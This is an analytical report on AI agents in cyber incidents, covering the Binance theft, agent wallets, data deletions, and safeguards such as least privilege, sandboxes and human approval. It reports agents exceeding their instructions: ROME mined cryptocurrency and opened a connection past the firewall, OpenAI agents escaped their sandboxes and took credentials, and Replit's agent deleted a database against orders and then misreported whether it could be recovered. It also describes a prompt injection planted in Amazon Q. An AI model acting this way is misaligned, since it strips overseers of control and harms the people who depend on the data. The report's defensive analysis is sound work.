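Binance confirms that the attackers used one of its AI tools, but nobody has shown that an AI agent planned the theft or carried it out. Neither The Block nor The Business Times describes what the tool could do. If it ran commands on colleagues' computers over several steps, it would count as a hijacked agent, which the attackers would have taken over through an employee's computer without needing to plant text for it to read. If it only answered questions about the company's systems, it was closer to a reference manual than to an agent. Investigators could tell which it was from a log of its actions.

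The evidence from the laundering is weaker. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that Chainalysis observed thousands of transactions in a short period and concluded that the thieves were using automation. But an ordinary script can send thousands of transactions, and criminals were using such scripts long before AI agents existed.

*North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, which is a much more cautious claim than the article's title. TRM Labs also describes North Korean groups using AI to search for software flaws, but it is describing their methods in general.

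The evidence is firmer for a separate campaign that the FBI calls FaceStealer. The attackers invited victims to video meetings and played recorded or deepfake videos of people the victims knew. They then faked a technical problem, and the "fix" installed malware. The Justice Department estimated the losses at more than $400 million in 18 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOJ Seizes $1.2B From Binance Theft, Disrupts FaceStealer* (2026). In these cases people used AI to make a convincing fake, which doesn't require an agent.

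The security firm CertiK says the largest cryptocurrency breaches of 2026 came from compromised credentials and devices, and the Binance theft fits this pattern. Such thefts begin with someone deceiving an employee or getting into a computer. Xiao and colleagues deliberately left them out of their benchmark, so their tests measure how well agents find mistakes in code.

### Agents with wallets of their own

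An owner can also give an agent money to manage. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, describes a service that Binance launched in August to let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. The service has no built-in limit on losses, but customers can set one by giving the agent a separate sub-account, so that it can lose only the money in that sub-account.

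IC3's researchers worry about a more extreme case they call an unstoppable autonomous agent. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape its sandbox and copy itself elsewhere. With a wallet, it could pay for what it needed without its former owner's approval. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources as a new class of AI, and calls for the risks to be clarified now.

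Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for a person's approval, but it doesn't make the model more capable, and whoever runs the agent's server can still switch it off. To become unstoppable, the agent would have to run somewhere that isn't controlled by anyone willing to stop it.

According to the survey, agents cannot yet copy models onto outside systems, and in the tests it cites, models had particular trouble with identity checks. Palisade's agents have since copied freely available models onto outside servers, but researchers had prepared those servers for them. A seller who accepts cryptocurrency and asks for no identification would remove one of the remaining obstacles.

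The survey also covers ways cryptography could make AI safer. In the University of Bern (2026) announcement of the survey, co-editor Ari Juels says that combining the two technologies naively "can be like soldering Jell-O", but that cryptographic tools could make AI systems more reliable.

### ROME's unrequested mining

One agent may already have tried to make money without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a research team connected to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME to write software. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns new coins by doing calculations that help maintain a ledger.

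The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alerts kept coming, the researchers compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was running code. They report that the agent had diverted some of the servers' chips to mining cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could let someone there get past the firewall. The prompts hadn't asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them.

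The developers confirm ROME's part, and by their account it exceeded its instructions. But they don't say how much it mined, how often, or who controlled the address that would receive the coins, and their description doesn't show that ROME ever held any money.

The reason for the mining is also unclear. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent didn't consciously decide to mine and describes the mining as a way to get a higher score in training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the developers' statement that the tasks didn't call for mining. The agent may instead have run downloaded code that contained a hidden mining program. The developers say their logs show the agent starting the relevant actions itself, but that would be true in either case. If the developers published the logs, outsiders could check what happened.

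The team tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team also built training examples in which the agent takes a safe route instead of a tempting but unsafe shortcut.

Mining is a poor way for an agent to support itself on rented machines. If the coins were worth more than the rent, the owners would normally mine the coins themselves. ROME's mining could make money only because Alibaba was paying for the machines.

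### What an agent would have to earn

An agent that wanted to run independently would have to cover its costs. At Air and colleagues' price of $5–8 an hour for two data-centre chips, enough for a mid-sized free model, a 30-day month costs

720 hours × $5 = $3,600 to 720 hours × $8 = $5,760

or $120–192 a day. The agent would have to earn twice as much to pay for a second copy of itself.

The agent would need between two and just over three successful thefts a month if each brought in $1,847, the average in the smart-contract tests. GPT-5 found only two opportunities for theft in a search covering six months of new contracts on one blockchain, so the agent would have to find them six to nine times as fast. Other blockchains would give it more targets. But a model that fits on two chips may be less capable than a leading commercial one, and the calculation does not account for rivals taking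 the money first.

Because thefts vary so much in size, the monthly average may overstate how constrained the agent is. A single theft of $100,000 would pay for the server for 17 to 28 months. An agent that failed nearly every time could keep running after one success of that size, as long as its bills were paid until then.

AI agents have so far had difficulty earning money through honest work. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave generous discounts to staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When one customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, the model didn't take the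 sale.

The business did better in a later version of the experiment, which used newer models and better tools. Anthropic now considers the idea of an AI running a business less far-fetched, but writes that "the gap between 'capable' and 'completely robust' remains wide". A shop making a profit of $1 an item would have to sell 120 to 192 items every day to pay for the two chips. It would also have to deal with customers trying to rob it, whereas the office staff at worst played tricks.

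### Freezing and tracing stolen coins

A thief may be unable to spend stolen coins. Some are stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The company can freeze them at any address. Tether and Circle, two of the largest issuers, helped to freeze some of the coins stolen from Binance within a day of the theft. By 12 November, American authorities counted more than $2.7 billion frozen, about 43% of the total stolen.

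Returning frozen coins to their owners takes a separate legal process, and by the same date the Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion. Bitcoin, which made up about a quarter of the stolen funds, has no issuer that could freeze it. TRM Labs estimated soon after the theft that the attackers had already moved $2.4 billion "beyond any issuer's reach".

Even those coins are traceable, because every transfer appears on a public ledger. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and urged exchanges to block payments from them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that investigators can follow the funds in real time. He expects the thieves to split them into smaller amounts and launder them through smaller exchanges over months.

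These defences would do less against an agent that stole a few thousand dollars at a time. The FBI, the Secret Service and the large issuers worked on the Binance case, but they are unlikely to do the same for a contract that loses $1,000 in fees. The developers of both contracts with new flaws were hard to reach even before any theft, since one never answered the researchers' warning and the other had left no contact details.

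An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet would face the same controls whenever it exchanged coins for ordinary money. American rules apply mainly to the businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for dollars, and these businesses usually check their customers' identity. The agent could avoid these controls by paying only sellers who accept cryptocurrency directly, if it could find enough of them to keep its server running.

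## How an institution is brought to a halt

An intruder can get into an institution's systems without stopping its service, as agents did at Hugging Face and Medicare. AI agents have caused a halt in only a few confirmed cases, all small.

### Four ways a service stops

The dental clinic could close for any of these reasons:

| What goes wrong | In the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody or something damages the data or the controls | An agent deletes the appointment book, or an intruder changes the settings on the steriliser |
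| A supplier that many organisations share fails | The company that hosts the booking system goes offline, along with every clinic that uses it |
| The institution shuts itself down as a precaution | The manager sees signs of an intruder and disconnects every computer until an expert has checked them |
| Staff can't fall back on manual work | Nobody has a printed list of the day's patients, so the dentists don't know who is coming or who is allergic to what |

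When an institution has no manual fallback, a technical fault often halts it. With a printed list, the clinic could lose its computers for a morning and still treat most of its patients. But some work can't be done by hand. Supermarket staff can take cash without a computer, but they can't keep fish cold without refrigeration. A bank can also halt without a technical fault if too many customers withdraw their money at once.

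### Why a spare doesn't always help

Suppose the clinic pays for two internet connections, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both cables run through the same cabinet in the street, a car that hits the cabinet cuts off both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault disables several things at once because they share a supplier or component. In a simple model,

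chance that both are down = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)^2

where p is the chance that one connection is down and β is the share of that downtime that comes from the shared cause. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the clinic is offline for about 9.5 hours a year, nearly 11 times as long as before. A third connection through the same cabinet would only reduce that to about 8.8 hours.

The same reasoning applies to many institutions at once. France has about 10,000 food shops and similar sites. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a refrigeration failure on any night (an assumption for illustration), about ten would fail on a typical night, and a night with more than 25 failures would happen only about once in 150 years. On one night in October 2026, about 700 failed because an attacker could reach all of them in much the same way.

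A shared AI model carries the same risk, since one faulty update could disrupt the bookings of thousands of clinics on the same morning.

### The scale of the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that caused the largest common-cause failure in computing so far. AI agents were not involved. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows, and the update made it check a 21st value in a list of only 20. Computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

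Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices failed, less than 1% of the total. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and government offices. *The global tech outage showed how we're just one mistake away* (Morrow, 2024) recounts that airlines cancelled 5,000 flights that day and that the 911 emergency line stopped working in some areas of the United States. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Dario Amodei forecasts that an AI botnet could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least 37 times that amount, although the Parametrix figure leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

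CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because someone had to go to many of the computers and delete the bad file by hand. If every device had needed 15 minutes of work, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years.

Many institutions slowed down but did not stop. Francis Haysom, an analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *Botched software, crappy computers, hybrid clouds* (2024), pointed out that air traffic control had not failed. The outage hit supporting systems such as check-in, boarding-pass scanners and train crew schedules. Staff went back to paper, and queues grew.

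An agent with permission to install software on all of a company's computers could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's at that company. To cause one as large, it would need that permission at thousands of organisations.

### When a company's own agent deletes its data

The best-known recent story of an AI agent wiping out a company's work is also one of the least certain. The Swedish channel TV4 postponed the new season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November 2026 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

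TV4 changed its explanation, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindquist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own. Later TV4 announced that, according to its investigation, human error at Mastiff was to blame, not AI.

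The agent's role is therefore alleged, and TV4 denies it. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an employee who gave an agent permission to delete the season would also have made a human error. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, from the same site, nevertheless presents the agent's role as fact.

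Nobody disputes that Mastiff's backup failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to redo what Aftonbladet's source called several hundred days of work. TV4 lost one programme but stayed on the air.

An AI agent is confirmed to have deleted a live database in July 2025. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his database after he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore them. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's application was still an experiment, so no institution stopped serving the public.

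The clearest confirmed outage happened at DataTalks.Club, a small online school. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs its courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to manage the school's servers. While removing duplicates, the agent ran a command that deleted the live course platform and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups he could see were gone too. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found another copy and restored it about a day later.

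The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and that the agent decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. Service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon confirms the interruption but calls it user error, because an engineer had wider permissions than intended. Customers in one region lost a tool for checking their spending but could still use the computers they rented.

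### What attackers have done with agents

Criminals who use agents have mostly stolen data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one attacker had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways in, collected logins and helped decide which files to take. It also analysed victims' financial records to work out how much ransom to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

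Anthropic had records of what the attacker asked for and what the model did, so the agent's part is confirmed. The company banned the accounts involved. The attacker chose to threaten to publish the stolen files rather than lock them, so the victims could keep working, and Anthropic reported no hospital or emergency service that had stopped. But someone with the same access could have locked the files, and ransomware has forced hospitals to turn patients away in other attacks.

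Three warnings in November 2026 describe more automated attacks, which again did not halt an institution. One of them, an FBI alert of 13 November, concerns ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. Some attackers who used it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

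Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that in one of the intrusions in the alert, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and so gained access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. An intruder who deletes an institution's backups can turn a repairable fault into a long closure, but the reports mention only access.

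Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes an attacker's server that Google's researchers found open to anyone on the internet. It ran a system called exploit_agent, which used several language models to turn newly released security patches into working attacks and then launched them, with no person involved in those stages. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google had not seen attackers fully automate this work before, though Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that the report distinguishes it from an attack that is autonomous from start to finish.

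Bell Canada made the third statement after an intruder entered its systems on 17 November. Its spokesperson Ellen Murphy said an "agentic threat actor" had taken customers' names, addresses, account numbers and payment dates, but that customer services were not affected (quoted in Hudes, 2026, *Bell investigating agentic cyberattack that exposed customer information last week*). So far, the agent's involvement is only Bell's allegation. Bell has not explained what it meant by "agentic", and NetNewsLedger cautions in *Bell says intruder stole business customer data in Nov. 17 cyberattack* (2026) that the term alone doesn't establish that an AI system carried out the intrusion.

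Global Affairs Canada learned on 25 November that someone had breached its online system for export controls. The department took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. Foreign minister Anita Anand said the attackers appeared to have used "AI-enabled tools", according to BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. Those tools might have been either agents or just chatbots that helped someone write code.

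### No known halt from a hijacked agent

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an outsider stopping an organisation's service by hijacking its agent. The closest attempt was in July 2025, when someone slipped an instruction into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to wipe users' files and the servers they rented from Amazon. A mistake in the instruction kept it from working, and Amazon reported no damage to customers.

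Other attackers have used their victims' agents to steal. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated malware that told an AI tool on the victim's computer to help it find login tokens. Google's November report describes a suspected North Korean group that changed the settings of Claude Code inside cryptocurrency companies. When a developer started Claude Code, it could download a program that let the attackers back in.

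The absence of known cases in which an institution was halted is only weak reassurance. An attacker who can make an agent search for tokens may also be able to make it delete files, if it has permission. And a company that finds its data gone may blame the agent, or the employee who ran it, without checking whether an attacker planted text for the agent to read.

### The supermarket refrigerators

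In the early hours of 12 October 2026, refrigerators across France began heating up. Jeremy Beziaud, who manages an Intermarché supermarket in Normandy, found his freezers at 40°C when he arrived. Attackers had got into controllers that let contractors monitor refrigerators over the internet and set off long defrosting cycles, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*.

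The Indian Express' *How hackers overheated French supermarket fridges* reports that economy minister Roland Lescure told parliament the attack had hit 700 of the country's 10,000 sites. Intermarché counted 300 affected stores and Carrefour 80. Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos* adds about 30 Monoprix stores and fewer than 100 from Coopérative U. A later report by French security agencies also listed small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories among the victims. At least 15 fires broke out as the equipment overheated.

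Most of these shops lost part of their service. Beziaud's refrigerators were running again later that day, but he threw out all his fresh food and expected replacing it to take nearly a week. Antony Bohne, a store manager in Paris, saved most of his fruit and vegetables because one of his suppliers had received an alert at 4 a.m., but that was too late to save the frozen food.

Estimates of the financial damage are hard to reconcile. Intermarché reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in a single day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). Beziaud discarded €3,000 in products. If all 300 Intermarché stores had lost that much, the total would be €900,000. The chain's figure may include lost sales and repairs, or other stores may have lost far more. Another supermarket owner put the cost for the whole country at up to tens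 of millions.

Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Senate that the attackers had exploited "elementary" security failings. Owners had connected refrigeration equipment directly to the internet and protected it with weak passwords, according to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*. Kevin Tellier of the French security firm Synacktiv thought a 15-year-old could have done it (Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*). Danfoss, which made many of the controllers, said most were obsolete models that no longer received updates.

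Three weeks later, on 2 November, a second wave of attacks raised temperatures in shops in at least eight countries, according to AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026). Reuters later counted a dozen countries. This wave was much smaller than the first, with just over 100 sites affected in early reports. It reached about 15 of Carrefour's 700 Belgian stores and six of roughly 800 Coop stores in Sweden. The Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel had started to secure its customers' equipment after the French attack, but about 10% remained unprotected, including some in the shops that the attackers hit.

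The attackers also reached refrigerators at French blood banks in November. Staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores by hand, which was possible as long as they noticed in time and had the space.

### No evidence of an agent in the refrigerator attacks

Nobody has shown that an AI agent was responsible for either wave. A technician at a store near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests automation (Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*), but an ordinary script could do that. Amir Preminger of the security firm Claroty thinks a person must have guided the attack, because mistyping a number wouldn't start a defrosting cycle. That makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't show what software the person used.

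On 9 November France accused Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit that it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, of the cyberattack. Its evidence is the infrastructure the attackers used, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. None of this evidence suggests that an AI agent was involved. Iran rejects the accusation as "baseless", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

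US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed AI for the French attack. Bloomberg's *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reports that he said "That was a Chinese model" in a speech on 12 November. He spoke of 150 stores, far below the French figure, and gave no technical evidence. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* also objects to the lack of evidence. As a Chinese state newspaper, Global Times has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. Even if Bessent has evidence he can't publish, the attackers might have used a model only to write a script or find exposed refrigerators.

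AI could still make similar attacks cheaper. After the October attack in France, researchers at Claroty used widely available AI tools to take control of a test refrigeration controller. This took 28 minutes and cost $6, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail. The researchers exploited flaws that Claroty had described in August. Strubel says the October attackers did not use the flaws already documented in Danfoss equipment, so Claroty's test doesn't show how their attack worked.

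### Ahold Delhaize switches itself off

On the day the French refrigerators overheated, the Dutch grocery group Ahold Delhaize announced a security problem in its network and took some systems offline to protect them. The Dutch cybersecurity centre saw no reason to think the two incidents were connected, and nobody has reported that an AI agent was involved in the Dutch one.

Ahold Delhaize took systems offline after a cyberattack. Its stores stayed open, but customers of its Dutch chain Albert Heijn could not use the websites and apps, and home deliveries stopped. Some shelves emptied because the company had also shut down systems at distribution centres. In the United States, employees of its Stop & Shop chain had trouble seeing their work schedules, according to TechRadar's *Ahold Delhaize takes systems offline after cyberattack*.

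Websites and apps were down for a week, and the company lost more than €200 million in sales. This led to a profit warning, even though it was less than one day's sales for the group, which sold about €89 billion of goods in 2024. The lost sales were probably also worth more than all the food that French shops threw away, although lost sales and destroyed stock aren't directly comparable.

A precautionary shutdown makes financial sense when

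q × L > C

where q is the chance that the intruder would otherwise cause serious damage, L is the cost of that damage and C is the cost of the shutdown. If an uncontrolled attack would have cost Ahold Delhaize €1 billion in sales (an illustrative figure), a shutdown that cost €200 million was worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above 20%. The British retailer Marks & Spencer shows how bad the alternative can be. A cyberattack in 2025 disrupted its online services for four months and cut its operating profit by an estimated £300 million.

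Faster attackers make q harder to judge. If an intruder can gain privileged access in three hours, as in the FBI's ARTEX cases, a company that spends a day investigating may be too late. To act in time, it has to shut down on weaker evidence, so more of its shutdowns will be unnecessary.

Some precautions cause little disruption. On 21 October researchers disclosed two flaws, discovered with AI, in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands to millions within hours, according to the internet company Cloudflare. Holcim, a Swiss maker of cement and other building materials, took its website down at about 9:30 that evening, installed the fixes and had it back before midnight. Losing a cement maker's website for an evening is less disruptive than stopping a grocer's deliveries for a week.

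### The November outages and the wrong suspect

Within five days in November 2026, Microsoft 365 failed around the world, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments. United Airlines and the software company Workday also had outages. Many people online suspected a cyberattack or rogue AI. Some bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

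Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin encouraged the AI theory on 16 November. He told Fox News he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks, then said a technology expert, whom he would not name, believed that "SI", or superintelligence, had been correcting its own code and overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* points out that Mullin named no such program and gave no technical evidence.

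The organisations reported more ordinary causes:

| Outage | Reported cause | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A software defect in network servers, made worse by extra traffic and missing capacity | Email and Teams failed for many users, and full recovery took more than 24 hours |
| FAA, 13 November | A contractor's installation of a router, followed by a flood of connection attempts | A ground stop of nearly five hours and at least 12,462 cancelled flights that day |
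| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Problems for other banks that were processing transactions with Chase |

Microsoft ruled out cyber activity and AI agents as causes of its outage. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*). JPMorgan gave its explanation to the conservative website Townhall, which published it in *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026).

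The FAA had expanded an AI program for managing air traffic three days before the ground stop. Outlook India reports that the program had no link to the failure, though Townhall found the AI theory convincing because of the timing. Investigators traced the trouble to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor had installed the new router. The network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and radio or radar became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for en-route traffic. Investigators have not yet established exactly why the installation had this effect.

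The Microsoft outage shows how a fault can spread without anyone directing it. About 14% of the server capacity was already out of use when a routine switch sent more traffic to the rest. Suppose the servers normally ran at 80% of capacity. Losing 14% of them would raise the load on the rest to 93%, and 8% more traffic would then overload them. Each server that failed would shift its work to the remaining servers, bringing them closer to failure. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

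AI may have raised the risk of such outages indirectly. Models now find security flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 of them in its monthly update in October, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Every fix changes working software, so it could cause an outage. If each fix had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so (again an assumption), the risk of at least one outage in a month would rise from 1.7% to 13%.

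That explanation is plausible for the general trend, but none of the three organisations has confirmed it for its own outage. The Microsoft defect dated from July, and the company didn't name a security fix as the cause in its preliminary findings. The FAA's outage began with new hardware.

### What evidence identifies an agent

The strongest evidence comes from the company that runs the model, because its records include the instructions, the model's output and the tool calls. This is how Anthropic was able to confirm the 2025 extortion campaign and OpenAI was able to link its agents to Hugging Face. An attacker who runs a free model on their own computers leaves no such records with a provider.

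Investigators then need traces from the attacker's side. A configuration file on the server that Google found contained keys for paid language models. A comment in Russian labelled them "for auto-exploitation", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The file, the program itself and the stolen data are together good evidence that an agent took part in real attacks. Amazon obtained another kind of evidence from decoys, computers it sets up to attract intruders, which captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November.

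Speed is much weaker evidence, as in the laundering of the Binance coins. A clue is useful only if it is much rarer in attacks without an agent. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that an agent carried out an attack. If changes several times a second appear in 95% of attacks by agents and in 90% of automated attacks without one, then by Bayes' rule, seeing them raises the suspicion only to about 10.5%. If a file of instructions for a language model turns up in half of agent attacks but only 1% of the others, finding one raises the suspicion to about 85%.

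The techniques may not help much in identifying an agent either. Anthropic reports that a 2025 espionage campaign used about as many hacking techniques as attackers it rates as a medium risk. The campaign stood out because an agent chained the techniques together. A log might show this if the intruder responds sensibly to each unexpected result within seconds, hour after hour. A fixed script can't do that, and a person would find it exhausting. Even then, a person may be approving the important steps, which the victim's log would not show.

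Finding an agent also doesn't establish the route. As with a disputed bank transfer, investigators need the agent's logs for that.

Bell could clarify its own case by publishing what led it to call the intruder agentic. It has shared technical traces of the attack with its business customers and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, so people outside the company may already be able to check that description.

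## Limits on access, recovery, and who is liable

The same ordinary precautions limit the damage to the dental clinic whether its next intruder is a person, a script or an agent. Most of these precautions are older than AI agents. They all take time, cost money or cause inconvenience, so owners are tempted to skip them.

### What each safeguard costs

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for the rule that an account should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent that looks up opening hours needs access to the web but not to the mailbox. The large American banks apply the same rule when they offer outside agents read-only access. Most of the work is in the setup, because somebody has to decide which permissions each job needs. If they allow too few, the agent gets stuck, and it is tempting to fix that by allowing everything.

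If the agent has its own account instead of using the manager's login, its actions are easy to pick out in the logs, and the manager can cancel its access without locking herself out. Many software companies charge per user, though, so the clinic may have to pay for another subscription.

A spending cap limits the loss to

largest loss = daily cap × days until somebody checks

With a cap of £500 a day and a weekly check, the clinic could lose £3,500. A daily check would reduce that to £500. A 24-hour delay on payments to new recipients would give the manager time to cancel a bad payment, but it would also hold up an urgent order from a new supplier.

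Network isolation restricts the systems an agent can contact. An agent limited to a short list of approved websites can't research new suppliers, and even a strict list fails if something on it gives access to other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but agents escaped through a shared internal service. After another escape in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its improved sandboxes, and some reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

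Backups can't recall an email or a payment, and they protect data from an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete them. In a 2024 survey by the security firm Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. The clinic needs storage for a separate copy and some staff time to practise restoring it.

In the hours before the data comes back, the clinic needs a printed patient list, and staff who know how to work from it. Having eight people practise for two hours twice a year takes 32 working hours a year.

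### Approval by habit

Another safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible, such as making a payment, permanently deleting data or emailing an outsider. This works only if the person reads the request before approving it.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

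Hospitals had the same problem long before AI agents. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of its drug safety alerts. Repetition may be part of the reason. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared.

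Suppose the clinic's agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Over 250 working days, the number of harmful actions that get through is

12,500 × 0.001 × (1 − d)

where d is the chance that the manager notices a harmful request. If she reads carefully and catches 90%, about one gets through each year. If she approves by habit and catches 30%, about nine do. Careful reading at 20 seconds per request would take her 17 minutes a day, and she would find something wrong only about once a month.

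The best remedy is to ask the clinic's manager for permission less often. Anthropic says that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do no harm outside the sandbox. The same reduction would leave the manager with eight requests a day.

The design of a warning also seems to affect whether people heed it. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. A request to approve a payment should show the recipient and amount recorded by the bank. The agent's own description is less trustworthy, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as an order for gloves.

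Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the whole job and stepping in when needed. That is reasonable for code they can easily restore, but too slow to stop a bank transfer. Watching can fail to prevent other losses too, as when Summer Yue's agent deleted her email while she was watching.

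### Five cases and the safeguards that fit them

These are judgments from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the safeguards in place.

| Case and the agent's part | Would probably have prevented the harm | Would have limited it | Would have made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer Yue's inbox (confirmed) | Permission to read and label mail but not delete it | A separate copy of the mailbox | A spending cap |
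| DataTalks.Club's course platform (confirmed) | A login that couldn't delete the live database | A backup outside the agent's reach, such as the copy Amazon found | A spending cap |
| Hugging Face (confirmed) | Sandboxes with no shared route to the internet | Separate, narrow credentials for each system | Backups, because the known harm was intrusion rather than lost data |
| Binance (use of an internal AI tool confirmed, an agent's part unproven) | Possibly, human approval of large transfers on a separate device | Withdrawal caps, delays and less money in hot wallets | Backups, because copying a ledger doesn't bring back coins |
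| French refrigerators (no evidence of an agent) | Keeping the controllers off the open internet | Temperature alarms, and staff ready to move the food | Backups of the shops' data |

Yue would have lost almost nothing under tighter permissions, because she wanted only suggestions. The choice is harder for Binance because its customers expect to withdraw money within minutes, and any delay long enough for a person to check large transfers would also slow down legitimate withdrawals.

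### What developers did after July

On 20 July, the day OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an earlier problem with a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed some of these failures, so it paused internal access to the model and wrote new tests.

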